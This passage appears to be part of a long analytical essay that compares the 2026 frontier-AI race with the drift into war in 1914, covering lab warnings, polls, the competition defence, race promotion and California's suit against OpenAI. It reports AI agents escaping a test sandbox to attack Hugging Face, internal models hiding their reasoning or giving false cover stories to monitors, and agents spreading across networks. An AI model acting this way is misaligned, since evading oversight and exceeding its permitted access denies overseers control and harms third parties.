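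Several more warnings came in September. On the 6th, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising this fast. He believed no company had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring means checking whether it does.

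Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

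Sam Altman of OpenAI said, more vaguely, that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

By late November the doubts had spread well beyond a few named people. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for her Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow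 its releases.

Some people suspect that these warnings are advertising, since saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt", and he is easy to believe because he gave up his career in the industry. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan would also be strange advertising, and Lennard, who distrusts the warnings, notes that AI shares fell that week. The New York legislator Alex Bores has a better complaint. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. A company can sincerely fear AI and still oppose a particular audit law, but the opposition suggests that it doesn't always act on that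 fear.

### The public and the government

Unawareness, the simplest reading of the metaphor, does not describe people who publish statements like these. It might still describe voters or officials.

Polls suggest that the American public is aware of the danger. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported on a newer survey, and at the end of that month Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

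The figures of 53%, 63% and 73% do not show a rising trend, because a person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* allows a fairer comparison over time. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Democrats are also more worried than Republicans. In a survey of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A Republican administration's own voters are therefore less alarmed than the country as a whole.

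SmarterArticles asks why the fear changes people's behavior so little. Its example is someone who might read Hubinger's estimate, perhaps mention it to someone nearby, and within the hour ask a chatbot to draft an email. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Continued chatbot use is weak evidence of sleepwalking, because one person who gives up a chatbot does not slow a frontier developer. Public policy is a better place to look for the fear's effect. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

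Voters can't easily know how far the technology has got. Mills reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Someone who judges AI by the chatbot on his phone may recognize that there is a danger but badly misjudge how close it is. Senator Sanders complained that the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming, and his complaint is more plausible about the speed than the scale.

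Officials have responded in different ways. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI "before it is too late". Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and another senator, Chris Van Hollen, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules. But on the day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead of America on AI.

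Bessent had obviously heard of the proposal to pause, so he was not unaware in the ordinary sense. But if Hubinger is right, something else does matter, because an AI that killed everyone would be just as bad if Americans had built it. Either Bessent thinks that outcome is too unlikely to count or he has not compared the two dangers. His remark does not show which. Failing to compare them would be a serious kind of blindness in a government that has to choose between them.

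### What a stated probability is worth

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is the kind of figure that is missing from the warnings of 1914, when Moltke and Grey foretold ruin in general terms. A number makes it possible to work out what the speaker has committed himself to. The world has about eight billion people, so a 10% chance of killing all of them amounts to

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million expected deaths.

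Hubinger's 10% estimate implies an expected loss of 800 million people, about sixty times the number of soldiers who died in the First World War on the higher of Clark's figures. Even if his estimate were ten times too high, the expected loss would be 80 million. People can say "10%" without calculating the expected deaths, or calculate them and still not feel much about the result.

The figure also rests on very little evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In Axios's list of estimates, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, considers doom a lot less likely than nuclear war. Elon Musk has said around 20%. Some of the people who give these estimates use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of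 civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A stated probability is therefore better evidence of how worried someone is than of how well they understand the danger.

One test of whether leaders in 1914 grasped the danger was whether their beliefs changed what they did. Amodei is the most useful person to test this way because his position changed within a year. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he saw room for a slight moderation. He also thought much stronger measures would require stronger evidence of imminent danger than anyone then had. By September, he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which companies make their models more capable.

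He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had convinced him that a similar but more capable group could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6–12 months such a group might take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

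In January, Amodei wrote 38 pages to wake other people up, saying that AI might be building the next generation by itself within a year or two. He was right about the direction but misjudged the speed, which surprised him within eight months. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reports that he called that growth a "warning sign", and the network titled a clip from the interview with his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. This is the best evidence that developers are partly blind to scale.

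Amodei did change course. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, whatever other companies did, and a company spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. These are real sacrifices, but he also said that "pacing does not mean halting model training".

Someone who grasped a 10% chance of extinction could still go on building the AI that might cause it. Suppose the total risk is 10% and would fall to 9.9% if one company closed. Closing would then save 8 million lives in expectation, which is a huge number but only a hundredth of the 800 million expected deaths from the full 10% risk. If the company's safety research lowered the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point, closing would raise the risk. An employee who believes this can understand the scale of the danger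 and still stay. Outsiders can't distinguish that employee by conduct from one who stays without ever having thought about the danger, and the same was true of the generals of 1914.

Several employees of frontier developers told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. These employees are among the people best placed to judge, though they spoke anonymously and may have other quarrels with their managers. In 1914, experts had a motive to hide their doubts from the civilians who relied on them. Many AI experts now state their doubts openly, so executives and ministers have less excuse for missing them than those civilians had.

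### How the moves combine

Developers accurately describe how their companies affect one another. According to Stanciuc, Coxon argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. Stanciuc calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy. In a podcast interview that Gardels summarises in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says he thinks the chief executives are "really quite terrified" but cannot get out of the race. He notes that Amodei and Hassabis have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

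The plan in Amodei's September essay starts from the same understanding. First, every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, who could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter to the other two steps because no company will keep to a limit for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

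Nobody who can draw up such a plan is blind, in the way Clark meant, to how each side's moves affect the others. But Moltke also foresaw the chain of mobilisations, and still treated each German move as forced. Pachocki comes close to this when he explains that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, because he believes it is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He also says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. If every company followed that argument, each would be building what the others had to defend against, as the powers of 1914 did. Pachocki seems to see the problem, because he warns that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and asks for international coordination.

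Bessent's remark shows less sign of this. He treats China's refusal to pause as fixed, whatever America does. A Chinese official could say the same about the United States, and both claims would hold as long as neither government tested them. Bessent may have good private reasons to think that China would refuse, but his argument leaves out the possibility that American speed is one reason China doesn't slow down.

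Developers have been more clearly surprised by how their own systems interact. According to Amodei, the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. Pachocki writes that companies now have to train AIs to cope with a variety of other AIs in rapidly changing surroundings. OpenAI's head of strategic futures has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and has likened them to "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". A company might predict its competitors' every move and still fail to predict what a thousand copies of its own model will do together. The third reading of Clark's metaphor fits AI well here, though machines rather than governments make the choices that combine.

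### If the danger is not real

Several writers deny that an AI catastrophe is coming, or that the people predicting one deserve so much attention. If they are right, there is no coming loss of control for developers and governments to be blind to.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He objects more to the framing than to the probabilities. He says journalists assume that people who build a technology know best where it will lead, and that they asked little about the basis of Coxon's and Hubinger's claims. When Hinton told a BBC presenter that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", her only reply was "Wow".

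Ball is right that being good at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, and Hinton's remark about wild guesses supports him. But how a belief spreads is weak evidence of whether it is true, and the industry did not invent this belief by itself. Ball's own examples include two people who were not selling AI, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

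Lennard leaves open what the executives believe. She objects that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms AI already does. She also finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. A government has limited time for AI, so a false alarm about extinction could draw attention away from better-founded complaints. There is little sign that this has happened among the public. Commenting on the Quinnipiac University Poll, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

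The most direct denial comes from the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, won't be nearly enough. He considers the idea that models will improve themselves into superintelligence a trope that Silicon Valley has repeated since the 1960s, and thinks it lets people discuss disasters without getting into technical details.

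Newport wrote this in September, and events since then have made it harder to defend. In November an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. OpenAI had already announced an "automated research intern", an AI that helps with the company's own research, so self-improvement is no longer only a trope. These achievements do not amount to superintelligence, and Mills writes that internal models have yet to surpass people in virtually every field. But Pachocki points out that an AI does not have to exceed every human ability to be very dangerous, only enough of them. So Newport could be right about superintelligence but wrong that catastrophe is out of reach.

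His other argument holds even if he is wrong about that. He thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is OpenAI's hacking test, which he compares to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will finish a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects more such "cyber mayhem" and wants the government to intervene. If he is right, the developers' fault is the opposite of a sleepwalker's, because they focus so much on an imagined disaster that they neglect the ordinary safety of their experiments.

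### What leaders could know then and can know now

The leaders of 1914 could study earlier wars, even if many drew comforting lessons from them. AI developers have no comparable record, because nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligence. The nearest evidence is the behaviour of weaker systems, and it is uncertain how much that reveals about stronger ones. Pachocki says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. He describes the largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. A developer who fails to foresee a disaster under these conditions is less blameworthy than a general who ignored the Russo-Japanese War, but has more reason to be careful. This ignorance is also a reason to doubt confident predictions that no disaster will come.

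Small incidents can partly make up for the lack of a precedent if people learn from them. Amodei thinks the attack on Hugging Face is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, or because it was one company's failure. Military experts before 1914 similarly explained away the losses of the Russo-Japanese War. One AI chief executive told Russell he expected no effective government action before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and he considered that the best case. In the worse case, the first disaster large enough to persuade governments would be irreversible.

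Evidence of danger may also become less reliable. For several years, developers have watched for dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing anything down. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Generals before 1914 often misread their evidence about weapons such as the machine-gun, but those weapons did not behave differently when observed.

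A declaration of war also has a date, whereas the most important moment in the development of AI might pass unnoticed. Russell defines it as the point at which AI that people cannot control is fewer years away than a method for controlling it. If uncontrollable AI is eight years away and the method six, people have two years to spare. If AI then speeds up its own development, so that uncontrollable AI is only four years away while the method still needs six, they are two years short, although nothing has gone wrong yet. Most of the people Russell talks to believe this point has already passed.

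With those numbers, slowing AI development enough to delay the dangerous systems by two years would just close the gap, if safety research kept its pace. If the slowdown halved the speed of both, the dangerous systems would be eight years away and the solution twelve, which would still be too late. Amodei thinks that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Pachocki also wants companies to slow down when they lack confidence in their safety measures, but he observes that past advances in alignment and monitoring were closely tied to advances in AI itself.

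## Who is responsible if the AI race ends badly

People who fear an AI catastrophe and still build the most capable models usually argue that if their company stopped, a competitor would carry on, perhaps with less care. Judging the leaders of 1914 raises the same difficulty. When every participant can point to the others, nobody seems responsible for the disaster, although particular people made each of the decisions that led to it.

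### The competition defence

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them. They thought society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition pressed every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

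The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists among the signatories Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, Pachocki and the chief research officer at OpenAI, and leading figures at Google DeepMind and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Companies willing to slow down if their rivals do must know this about one another.

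*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, the day Amodei called for a slower pace, the four biggest developers all endorsed one within nine hours. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. The endorsements show that the companies agreed on the goal, unlike the governments of July 1914. The companies still may not be able to keep to a slower pace, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma are tempted to race even when they agree.

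Anthropic has defended its decision to keep developing AI by pointing to competition. Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's September essay, quotes the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. This is probably right about the race as a whole. But a company still has a choice about taking part, because one that leaves at least stops adding to the danger.

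One way to test whether a company is racing only because its rivals are is to offer it a rule that binds them all. A company in that position should welcome the rule, while one that wants to win will probably oppose it. The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei has asked for legislation. OpenAI has supported the idea of a slower pace but opposed compulsory audits in some states, and one of its founders, Greg Brockman, helped to launch a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular rule, but if it opposes one rule after another, its claim that it races only because others do becomes hard to believe.

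### Who promoted the race

Röhl and Mombauer objected to accounts in which Europe drifted into war and no one in particular was to blame. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* raises a similar objection about AI and gives names and sums of money.

In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". Scale AI and Palantir, two companies that sell AI to the military, cited China when they lobbied for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration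 in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Companies also used competition with China to argue for less regulation. In 2024, California considered a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for a national AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in the argument for looser copyright rules. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay in 2024 warning that the survival of the free world was at stake. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more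 than $1.5 billion.

Amodei is part of this history too. In 2024 he described an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would build AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. He now wants to slow AI development but keep the chip controls.

People who profit from a threat have a motive to exaggerate it, but the threat can still be real, and Transformer allows that some of the promoters believed what they said. Its evidence about China matters more. China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

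Published plans are weak evidence about a programme a government would want to keep secret, but a huge concentration of computing power would be hard to hide. A rival also doesn't need a state project to be dangerous. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a company that stays close behind might benefit if the Americans slowed down. The evidence is therefore stronger against a Chinese government sprint to superintelligence than against Chinese competition in general.

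Talk of a race can also help to start one. Samm Sacks, an expert on China's technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant pointed out that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is writing a paper on the subject with Transformer's author, calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If he is right, the promoters misdescribed China and also made a real race more likely.

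### Building what one fears

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes a simpler objection in its title. The objection applies whether or not the product is that dangerous. An engineer who opened a bridge believing it had a 10% chance of collapsing would deserve blame even if it stood for a century. Some people at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction at about 10%, and Samuel Marks, an engineer there, has written that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe the way drivers could choose another bridge.

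Marks's remark appears in Newport's post *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Newport doesn't accept that competition forces the companies to continue. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days unsupervised. Most customers don't need them, so he believes OpenAI and Anthropic could stop working on them "with essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". He guesses that the companies' real motive is a belief that such agents will lead to a superintelligence that saves or destroys the world.

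If Newport is right about the revenue, the competition defence fails by its own reasoning. But OpenAI ran its hacking test to find out what its models could do, and a company that never ran such tests might sell an equally capable model while knowing less about it. The better criticism is that OpenAI ran the test without being able to contain the agents. Competition excuses this only if proper containment would have taken a great deal of time.

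The developers reply that a careful company at the front is better than a careless one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his version of this a "Race to the Top". He means that a company can make good practices attractive enough for its rivals to copy, not that it should build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

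This is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, but a rival has less reason to copy one that would make it lose the lead. Amodei also admits a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence over the others but its lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's own proposals are perhaps better evidence of the strategy's limits, since after six years of trying to set an example, he wants laws to make other companies follow it.

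### How certain is the rival?

The developers' reply resembles the case for a preventive war, because both depend on how likely the feared future is. A developer deciding whether to race has a threshold like that of the government considering war in the earlier example.

Suppose that a careless rival, if left alone, has a probability *q* of building superintelligence, and that its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer can enter the race and is sure to win it, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If it stays out, the risk is 0.1*q*. Entering reduces the risk only if

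0.06 < 0.1*q*,

so *q* must be more than 60%. A careful developer that enters when *q* is 40% raises the risk from 4% to 6%, even though it is more careful than its rival.

A government may also fear a rival's victory in itself. If it considers defeat half as bad as a catastrophe, the expected harm from staying out is *q*(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55*q*, and racing looks better once *q* is above about 11%. If it considers defeat just as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold falls to 6%. Someone who agrees with Bessent that "nothing else matters" will therefore race even when a rival is unlikely.

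The example assumes that the careful developer always wins and that its decision doesn't affect the rival. But its entry might frighten the rival into trying harder. If *q* rose from 40% to 90% as a result, the developer could later say the rival had been coming all along. Moltke's belief that war was inevitable was similarly dangerous because it led him to recommend measures that made war more likely.

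Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control also depends partly on *q*, because they assume that China will race regardless of any agreement it signs. Transformer's evidence weakens that assumption but doesn't address their objection about verification. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This suggests that the two governments can cooperate a little, though reporting an accident is much easier than giving up a lead.

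### Contribution, power and knowledge

Responsibility for 1914 was divided partly by asking what each government contributed, whether it could have stopped the war, and what risk it knowingly took. The same questions have different answers for companies and governments in the AI race.

The frontier developers contribute most directly to the race, because they build the models. The US government has contributed by revoking President Biden's executive order on AI and declaring a race for dominance. Transformer's evidence suggests that the Chinese government has done less to drive the race towards superintelligence, though it has encouraged the use of AI throughout the economy.

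No developer can stop the race by itself. The US government has much more power, because it could impose the same limits on all American developers and allow them to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Leonhard thought Germany and Britain were best placed to calm the July Crisis, and the US government is in a similar position now. It does not control China, but it can't use China to excuse its failure to prevent accidents like OpenAI's, since better containment need not have slowed America down much.

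The developers' leaders know the risk best and have described it in public. Some officials who could restrain them don't believe them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who sincerely thinks this is not knowingly gambling with human survival. He may still be to blame if he has not examined the evidence carefully, especially when the people building the technology tell him he is wrong.

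The leaders of the American frontier developers therefore seem to be knowingly taking the largest risk, while the US government could do the most to reduce it. After a catastrophe, neither could excuse itself by blaming the other. The developers would not all be equally responsible. A company that let outsiders inspect its work and supported binding rules would have a better defence than one that fought them.

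### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". In law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm, so a company can be at fault without having realised what it was doing.

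Foreseeability matters here because nobody seems to have ordered the attack. The broadcaster KQED explains that OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment or break into another company. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, deliberately removed their safeguards, and tested them in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

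The state goes further and accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It blames a culture that put growth before safety, and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. That wording leaves room for doubt about what the company knew, because missing the signs would mean it never saw them. California has yet to prove either.

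California's suit against OpenAI relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major developer had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with Bonta's office, but California alleges that the company obstructed the investigation.

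OpenAI's reply is somewhat persuasive, because Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Those incidents may be a reason to sue other companies too. But if every developer already knew about the problem, OpenAI's accident was easier to foresee.

*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta told reporters he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the critic Marx (2026) also distrusts stories about "rogue" agents. He thinks these stories impress investors, and he sees the companies themselves as the greater threat.

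California names two OpenAI organisations as defendants. Florida had already sued both the company and Altman personally. The state alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that they knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Suing a chief executive is closer to what Röhl did when he named the men around the Kaiser. If only the company pays, its shareholders may bear most of the cost of its executives' decisions.

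California's use of OpenAI's warnings could discourage companies from publishing their own. If a company's warnings help prove that it foresaw an accident, its lawyers may advise it to publish fewer. A law requiring companies to report risks and incidents would reduce this problem, because they could no longer protect themselves by keeping quiet.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

Warnings help people who don't know about a danger, so they might change the mind of an official who thinks AGI is a distraction. They are much less useful to an executive who fears extinction and has warned others about it, but keeps building AGI.

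Coordination suits companies and countries that would stop if the others did. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would have several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. They would disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that outsiders could check what they were doing.

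Liability and regulation can deter people who gamble knowingly by making the gamble less attractive. But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion. After human extinction, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. Lawsuits over smaller accidents may still make companies more careful before a large one, and California's suit could help in this way.

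Regulation can take effect before any harm occurs. Amodei proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The laws would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and set a pace for the most capable models. They would restrain a company that wanted to gamble and allow one that was afraid to slow down alone to do so. American lawmakers therefore don't need to decide which kind of company OpenAI or Anthropic is before they act. But American laws can't bind a developer in China, so the United States would also need an agreement it could verify, or good evidence that China was not racing.
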